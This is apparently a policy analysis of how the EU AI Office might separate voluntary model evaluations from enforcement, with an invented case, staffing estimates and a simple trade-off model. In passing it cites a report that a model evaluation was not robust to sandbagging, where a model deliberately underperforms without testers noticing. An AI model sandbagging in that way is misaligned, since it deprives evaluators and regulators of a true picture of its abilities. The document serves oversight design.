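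A permanent ban on using evaluations to support fines, or a complete barrier around systemic-risk evaluations, would require amending the Act. Only the Commission could propose the amendment, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, and the approaching deadline for the rules on high-risk systems gave everyone a reason to hurry. An amendment on the AI Office's internal files would have no such deadline.

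The precedents suggest that the strongest promises should be made in legislation. Eurostat's restriction is in a regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted. The Council required the ECB to separate its functions, and the ECB then wrote the detailed rules. A published Commission decision would probably be enough for a limited barrier with a referral threshold.

### Staff and money

The ECB had 1,073 approved posts for bank supervision in 2015, according to the European Court of Auditors, but it still shared lawyers, IT staff and auditors between supervision and monetary policy. The AI Safety Unit and the Regulation and Compliance Unit together have about 70 people, so with a barrier between them they would have to share even more staff or leave some work undone.

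Many of the AI Safety unit's staff have a background in cybersecurity, so the Office might be able to divide them into two groups. Dividing the experts in biology or in models that escape human control would be harder. If the unit had only two biosecurity experts, for example, one would have to test models alone while the other advised the case handlers, and neither would have a colleague to check their work.

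The Office could form a technical team for enforcement from some of the technology specialists it is now recruiting. But that would leave fewer specialists for the evaluators, unless the Office can hire more people than planned.

A separate technical team for enforcement would be easier to staff if the two units grew. If the team needed 15 people, taking them from AI Safety today would remove more than a third of that unit's staff. Pour Demain, as cited by Christoph, recommends a minimum of 160 people for 2030. If the two units grew to that size and kept their present proportions, AI Safety would have about 90 people, and the same team would take a sixth of them.

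Finding the specialists would probably be harder than paying them. The Office already struggles to recruit, and at least two of its staff moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. At an assumed cost of EUR 150,000 per person, 15 specialists would cost EUR 2.25 million a year, about 5% of the EUR 46.5 million that Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, gives as the Office's funding. Computing power, secure equipment and repeated tests would add to the cost.

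Outside experts could do some of the work. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission keep a standing list of them and appoint members of the scientific panel directly. But when the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any earlier evaluations the expert did for it, so relying on the same few people in every case could become a problem.

The Office could reduce the need for a second team by separating people case by case. For example, 24 testers could be split into four teams of six, each responsible for different companies. If the Commission opened a case against one company, the six who had tested its models would stay out of it, and the other 18 could advise the case handlers. But each team would need its own experts in cybersecurity, biology and other risks. At present, a single specialist can test for the same danger in every company's models and compare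 the results.

The shared director would remain a problem under this arrangement. The ECB addressed this by having supervisory staff report to the leaders of its Supervisory Board on their work and to the Executive Board on administrative matters. The AI Office could copy this by having evaluators report their findings to the Lead Scientific Adviser, while Sioli continued to manage their contracts and budget. The adviser would need enough independence from Sioli to withhold a finding when the rules required it.

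Such a compromise has a weakness that the auditors identified at the ECB, where the Supervisory Board did not control the staff and money it needed. If Sioli still decided on evaluators' promotions and the size of their team, the evaluators might find it hard to refuse a request for a file. Moving them to the Joint Research Centre would largely remove that pressure, but the AI Office would lose direct control of the technical staff it now depends on.

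## What the Office could still do under each design

The Commission already needs an Article 92 evaluation before it can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, even though evaluators and case handlers can apparently talk freely today. Separating the two groups would mainly change how soon case handlers learn of a problem and what evidence they can use afterwards.

### The five designs

The Commission could keep today's open flow of information or replace it with one of four alternatives.

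| Design | Who learns of a finding | Who may pass it on | Powers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open flow (today) | Evaluators and case handlers | Any official working on the matter | All |
| Use restriction | Evaluators and case handlers | Any official working on the matter | All, but the finding cannot be evidence for a fine |
| Barrier with a referral threshold | Evaluators, and case handlers if the finding is serious enough | The official who approves referrals | All above the threshold; below it, case handlers must discover the problem themselves |
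| Separate body | That body's staff, and the Office if the rules on sharing allow it | The head of that body | All, but with fewer technical staff in the Office |
| National institutes | The institute and probably its government | The institute, within its agreement with the provider | All, and the Office keeps its own evaluators for compulsory tests |

The Office keeps all its legal powers under each of these designs, but the designs can make a power useless in practice because case handlers cannot act on a danger they don't know about.

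The separate body could be another Commission service, such as the Joint Research Centre, or a new EU agency. Evaluators who moved to the Centre would still work for the Commission, so they could carry out Article 92 evaluations themselves. An agency would be outside the Commission, so the Commission would have to appoint it as an independent expert or ask Parliament and the Council to give it a role in the Act. In either case, the Office would lose more than a quarter of its staff, based on the June figures that Pisonero Hernández reported.

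### An invented case

Suppose in March 2027 a provider voluntarily lets the Office's evaluators test a model that is already on sale in the EU. The evaluators find that it can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computer network. During the test, one of the provider's engineers shows them an internal result from before the release, in which the model did much the same. The provider had left this result out of its safety report to the Office.

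The evaluators now know about a danger and an omission. They discovered the danger, which is one of the Commission's examples of systemic risk, through their own work, but they know about the omission only because an engineer was candid.

The table compares delays using invented numbers. It assumes that case handlers need one week to prepare a formal step, an Article 92 evaluation takes eight weeks, and a demand for mitigation takes two more. A referral across the internal barrier takes three weeks, a handover from a separate body takes four, and a national institute needs eight to settle what it may share. The table also assumes that the danger is serious enough to be referred across the barrier.

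| Design | Request for information and start of evaluation | Demand for mitigation | Interim measures | Fine over the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open flow | Week 1 | Week 11 | Possible from week 1 | Possible, using what the evaluators saw |
| Use restriction | Week 1 | Week 11 | Depends on the wording | Only with evidence obtained separately |
| Barrier with a referral threshold | Week 4 | Week 14 | Harder if only the danger crosses | Only if the omission crosses or the provider hands over the result |
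| Separate body | Week 5 | Week 15 | Possible from week 5 if it shares both findings | Depends on the rules on sharing |
| National institutes | Week 9 | Week 19 | Possible from week 9, with weaker evidence | Probably only if the provider hands over the result |

### The case under open flow

The evaluators tell the case handlers the same day. The Office can then request the internal result and consult the AI Board about an evaluation at the same time. It doesn't have to wait for the provider's reply, because it would be evaluating a systemic risk rather than compliance.

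The danger to hospitals meets the urgency requirement for interim measures. The omission suggests that the provider did not properly assess a risk it had already seen, which helps to show an apparent infringement. The Commission could also try asking the provider to restrict the model under Article 93(1)(c), which does not mention an evaluation. The provider would object that restricting a model cannot require less evidence than requesting mitigation, which is a milder measure.

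A fine would take longer, and the provider would have a defence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the code of practice names the stages at which a provider must disclose information but lets the provider define what is relevant. The provider could say it left out the internal test because it considered the test unrealistic. Evaluators who had seen the result could tell the case handlers whether this was plausible.

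Open flow has a drawback that is not in the table. The provider will probably end voluntary access once the formal request arrives, and other companies may tell their engineers not to show evaluators anything outside the agreed test.

### The case under a use restriction

A use restriction causes no delay at the start, because the case handlers learn everything immediately. The Office's later options depend on how the drafters word the restriction.

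If the rule bars the Commission from basing a fine on findings from voluntary tests, the Commission can still take interim measures, since they are not fines. If the rule bars it from using the findings to establish an infringement, interim measures are blocked too. The drafters might choose the second wording because it sounds more reassuring, and not realise until an emergency that it has this effect.

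Suppose the Office formally requests all internal tests of the model's hacking ability, and the provider leaves the result out again. The case handlers know the answer is incomplete, which is itself a ground for a fine, but their only proof is what the engineer showed the evaluators. The restriction therefore needs an exception for false or incomplete answers that a provider gives after the voluntary test. Similarly, American criminal law allows a witness who testifies under immunity to be prosecuted for perjury.

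A ban on indirect use would go much further. In *Kastigar* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors who compel testimony under immunity must prove that their evidence comes from an independent source. This can be very hard. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity on live television. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because the testimony might have influenced trial witnesses, and the prosecutor later dropped the case.

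The Commission would have the same difficulty if case handlers had read the evaluators' notes before drafting their request. It could also lose a simpler case, in which the provider ignored a demand for mitigation and then argued that the demand, and therefore the fine for ignoring it, came indirectly from the protected finding. A ban on indirect use should at least exempt such demands.

The restriction could instead cover only what the provider volunteered. In the invented case, it would cover the internal result but not the evaluators' own finding of the danger. This would reward candour without protecting the provider from the ordinary results of a test. Evaluators would have to record where each finding came from, and some findings would have mixed origins, such as a result from a test they ran because of an engineer's hint.

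### The case under a barrier with a referral threshold

Most thresholds would let the evaluators refer the danger, but they are less certain to cover the omission. The omission concerns the provider's conduct, so a rule that allows referral only of "serious dangers" would prevent the evaluators from passing it on.

The case handlers would then know that the model can help attack a hospital, but not that the provider had known this. They could open an evaluation and eventually demand mitigation. They could show the urgency needed for interim measures, but their case for an infringement would be weaker. If they asked for all relevant internal tests and the provider left the result out, they would not notice. The evaluators would recognise that the answer was incomplete if they saw it, but could not say so.

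The three-week referral delay could also prevent the Commission from ordering interim measures, because it can order them only before it opens proceedings. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it, but the final text kept it. If the case handlers open proceedings over other gaps in the provider's safety report while the referral is pending, the Commission may be too late to order interim measures by the time they learn of the danger. The Commission could argue that the hacking risk is a separate matter on which no proceedings are open, but the provider would dispute this.

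A barrier can also prevent the European Commission from reopening a case. Under Article 6, the Commission may reopen proceedings that it ended on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. If it had cleared the provider after reading the safety report, the omitted result would be a reason to reopen the case, but only the evaluators would know about it. A sensible referral rule would therefore cover evidence of concealment as well as evidence of danger.

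### The case under a separate body or national institutes

If the evaluators worked for the Joint Research Centre, the case could proceed almost as it does under open flow, because they could still talk to the enforcers. The four weeks assumed above apply to an agency with its own management and a formal procedure for sharing information. The Commission could then appoint that agency to repeat its test as an Article 92 evaluation. This would save time because the agency already has the test environment, but within weeks the company would see the agency it had voluntarily worked with working for the enforcers.

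A company could rely more on a promise from an agency than on one from a Commission service, because the law creating the agency could stop the Commission from ordering it to hand over a file. A Commission service's promise holds only as long as the Commission is willing to keep it.

If the Office relied on national institutes, it could learn of the danger but not the omission. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI Office run joint tests of released models and recognise each other's results. But they listed risk estimates that involve companies' proprietary data among the matters to keep separate, and the provider's internal result is such data. The UK institute might tell the Office that the model can attack hospital networks without disclosing what the engineer showed the institute's staff.

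The Office would still need its own Article 92 evaluation before demanding mitigation, but it would keep the evaluators to do it. No other design provides a protected place for voluntary tests without removing technical staff from the Office or requiring it to split them.

An institute inside the EU might have less freedom to stay silent. The EU treaties oblige member states to help the Union carry out its tasks, so the Commission could argue that a German institute must report a danger to hospitals across Europe. A company relying on the institute's confidentiality agreement would want to know whether this duty overrides it.

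### Getting the evidence again

The Office can regain much of what a barrier or use restriction takes away by making a formal request. If the internal result is in a file, a request for all tests of the model's hacking ability will cover it. Under *Orkem*, the provider could not withhold the file, because a company must hand over existing documents even if they prove an infringement. To get evidence of the danger itself, the evaluators or an outside expert can repeat the test under Article 92. The Office then has evidence it can use for any purpose, after a delay of a few weeks or months.

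A formal request can recover a finding only if the case handlers know to ask about it or happen to send a broad request for other reasons. If the finding stays below the referral threshold, they would not know to ask. They could still learn of the danger if a company that builds products on the model complains to the Office. But such a company may depend on the provider for its business, and Uuk warned that fear of retaliation could keep these companies quiet because the draft regulation did not expressly protect their identity.

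The evidence may also have changed or disappeared. The engineer might have described a result that nobody recorded. The provider might have replaced the model with a new version, so a repeat test would measure the new version instead. If the provider kept the old version, the Office can ask for it.

A repeated test can also give a different result even if the model is the same. Uuk quotes METR, an organisation that tests models, as saying its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately performed badly without the testers noticing. Evaluators with voluntary access may have seen the model's internal reasoning or tested a version without safeguards, and the formal request would have to ask for the same access. Uuk had recommended that the Implementing Regulation expressly mention versions without safeguards, but it does not.

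A provider can also delay, which in the invented case would leave hospitals exposed for longer. The Commission can fine the provider for refusing access, but may have trouble imposing a penalty for each further day. Uuk notes that the Act mentions periodic penalties but doesn't specify the grounds for them or a maximum, while the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets specify both.

The omission shows why access to a company's own records matters. An official who read only the safety report would have had no reason to doubt it. The campaign groups' open letter to EU leaders, as summarised by Uuk, similarly says that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results.

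### A simple test of the trade-off

Let *d* be the share of problems that providers disclose to evaluators, and *a* the share of disclosed problems that someone then acts on. Action can mean a demand from the Commission or a repair the provider makes after talking to the evaluators. By this measure, ring-fencing helps only if it raises *d* × *a*, the share of all problems that are both disclosed and acted on.

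Suppose that under open flow providers disclose 40% of problems and 90% of those lead to action. Behind a barrier they disclose 70%, but only half lead to action:

- open flow: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- barrier: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Disclosure is higher than under open flow by a factor of 1.75, but the rate of action is lower by a factor of 1.8, so the two designs are practically tied. Disclosure would have to reach 72% for them to be equal.

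A lower referral threshold sends more findings to the case handlers, so *a* rises, but providers become more careful and *d* falls. With further invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Arrangement | Disclosed (*d*) | Acted on (*a*) | *d* × *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open flow | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Low threshold: most findings cross | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Middle threshold | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
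| High threshold: only grave dangers cross | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| No referral at all | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The middle threshold does best here because the table assumes that companies respond gradually. If they distrusted any team that could refer anything at all, disclosure with a middle threshold might reach only 45%. The product would then be about 0.32, lower than under open flow.

The product also gives every problem equal weight. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems are severe and the rest are minor. Under open flow, if providers disclose 40% of each kind and the Office acts on 90% of those, it acts on 324 minor problems and 36 severe ones. With a barrier that allows only severe findings to be referred, providers might disclose 76% of the minor problems but only 20% of the severe ones. If half of the disclosed minor problems and 90% of the disclosed severe ones lead to action, that makes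 342 minor problems and 18 severe ones. The total is 360 under both designs, but the barrier halves the number of severe problems that lead to action.

The calculation also omits what the Office finds by compulsion. If the Office discovers and acts on a share *c* of the problems that providers do not disclose, the total becomes *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *c*. With *c* at 0.3, open flow gives 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, and the middle threshold gives 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. The middle threshold loses its advantage because the Office would have found some of the additional disclosed problems anyway. If the barrier also left the enforcers with fewer technical staff and *c* fell to 0.2, the middle threshold would give only 0.50.

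Weaker deterrence can also reverse the result. If companies took less care because fines had become less likely, there might be 120 problems instead of 100. By the same simple product, open flow would leave 64 of the 100 unaddressed, while the middle threshold would leave about 70 of the 120, even though it deals with a larger share. The product also counts a danger the same whether the Office tackles it in a week or after a year.

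Nobody can measure *d* directly, because there is no list of the problems that providers have kept to themselves. The Office could estimate it from incidents and leaks by checking, each time a problem became public, whether the provider had already told the evaluators. This would miss problems that never become public, but it would be better than a guess.

### Who sets the referral threshold

The people who write the threshold and those who apply it have different interests. Evaluators may set it too high because they depend on companies' goodwill for voluntary access, while case handlers would set it low. Sioli directs both units and is responsible for the results of both. If each company negotiated its own threshold, the company with the most dangerous model would have the strongest reason to ask for a high one.

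The Commission could publish the criteria in a decision and give individual findings to someone outside both units. The scientific panel could receive them, because the Act already lets it alert the Office to systemic risks. The panel had held only two regular meetings by the end of November 2026, so it would need a faster procedure for urgent findings, although it arranged a special meeting about the Hugging Face incident.

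Writing the criteria is hard because test results depend on choices about how to count. Martino Lena describes one such choice from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A model that completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40 would score 70% by OpenAI's method, but 30% if refusals counted as failures. With a referral threshold of 50%, the case handlers would hear about the model only if the Office used OpenAI's method. Martino Lena wants the Office to maintain a public list of the points at which providers make such choices. A referral rule would have to settle the choices that affect whether a model reaches the threshold.

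If the threshold is high, evaluators could learn of a danger that they are not allowed to report. Suppose the model in the invented case could plan the whole attack on the hospital but usually failed at the last step. The evaluators might expect a skilled criminal to complete that step easily, but the finding would not meet a threshold that required a complete attack. They could warn the provider, but the provider might do nothing. Some evaluators would resign or leak the finding, and a leak would damage the confidence that the barrier is meant to create.

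The opposite mistake is to set the referral threshold too low. A rule requiring evaluators to refer any finding "relevant to compliance" would cover nearly every weakness in a safety test. A rule letting them refer whatever worries them might be used rarely, but a company could not predict when. Under either rule, the company would treat the evaluators as enforcers, and the Office would still have to keep separate files and accept slower cooperation.

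A deadline could reduce both risks. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The AI Office could use a similar deadline for findings below the threshold. The evaluators would at first tell only the provider, and would refer the finding if the provider had not fixed the problem in time. They would refer grave dangers and concealment immediately. A company would be protected from referral for lesser problems only if it fixed them by the deadline. The evaluators would have to check each fix, which would take some of their limited time.

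### Hungary's proposal for EU teams inside AI companies

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper with a very different approach. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, described it on 1 December, before a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He said a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts could take part while companies were still developing and testing their most advanced systems. The team would assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model it judged too risky.

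This design allows the earliest action of any, and it is nearly the reverse of ring-fencing because the people who found a danger could also act on it. In the invented case, a FAST expert inside the company would probably have seen the internal result months before the model went on sale. The company would then have gained little by leaving the result out of the safety report, and the team could have insisted on better safeguards before any hospital was at risk.

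The staff around the team might also be more cautious. Stopping the development of a flagship model could cost a company more than a fine, so an engineer might hesitate to show a worrying result to someone with that power. But an expert with access to test logs would not need to rely on the engineer, so in terms of the simple test, FAST could learn of many problems that nobody had disclosed.

The current Act does not provide for such a team or let the Commission halt a model's development. The EU would need a new law or the companies' consent. For developers based in the United States, it would probably also need the American government's tolerance.

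Tanács's account does not specify whom the team would report to. If it belonged to the AI Office and shared everything, information would flow as openly as it does today, but the team would have more power. To separate prevention from punishment, the EU could instead let the team stop a dangerous project but forbid it to pass evidence to the officials who prepare fines. Companies might find this easier to accept, and the Office would not have to leave a danger unaddressed to keep them candid.

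The AI Office is looking at a milder version of the idea. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Unlike FAST, these evaluators would not be EU officials with the power to stop a project. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how much access they should have, how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work, what they may publish and on what grounds a provider may delay publication. It also suggests discussing cooling-off periods and rotation, which would help keep evaluators from getting too close to the company.

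The call's list of questions does not include whether an embedded evaluator may, or must, report a danger to the Office, though the Commission describes the list as illustrative. In the invented case, an evaluator with a right to publish could alert the case handlers by publishing, at the same time as everyone else. If the provider could delay publication for six months and the evaluator had no separate right to inform the Office, the case handlers would wait longer for the warning than under any internal barrier assumed here.

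Some companies may accept embedded evaluators without a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to them a few days after it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, according to Martino Lena. Tanács welcomed similar proposals from Amodei but said voluntary commitments were not enough and governments had to take them up. The invented case supports Tanács on at least one point, because a provider that had only volunteered to host evaluators could ask them to leave as soon as they noticed the omission.
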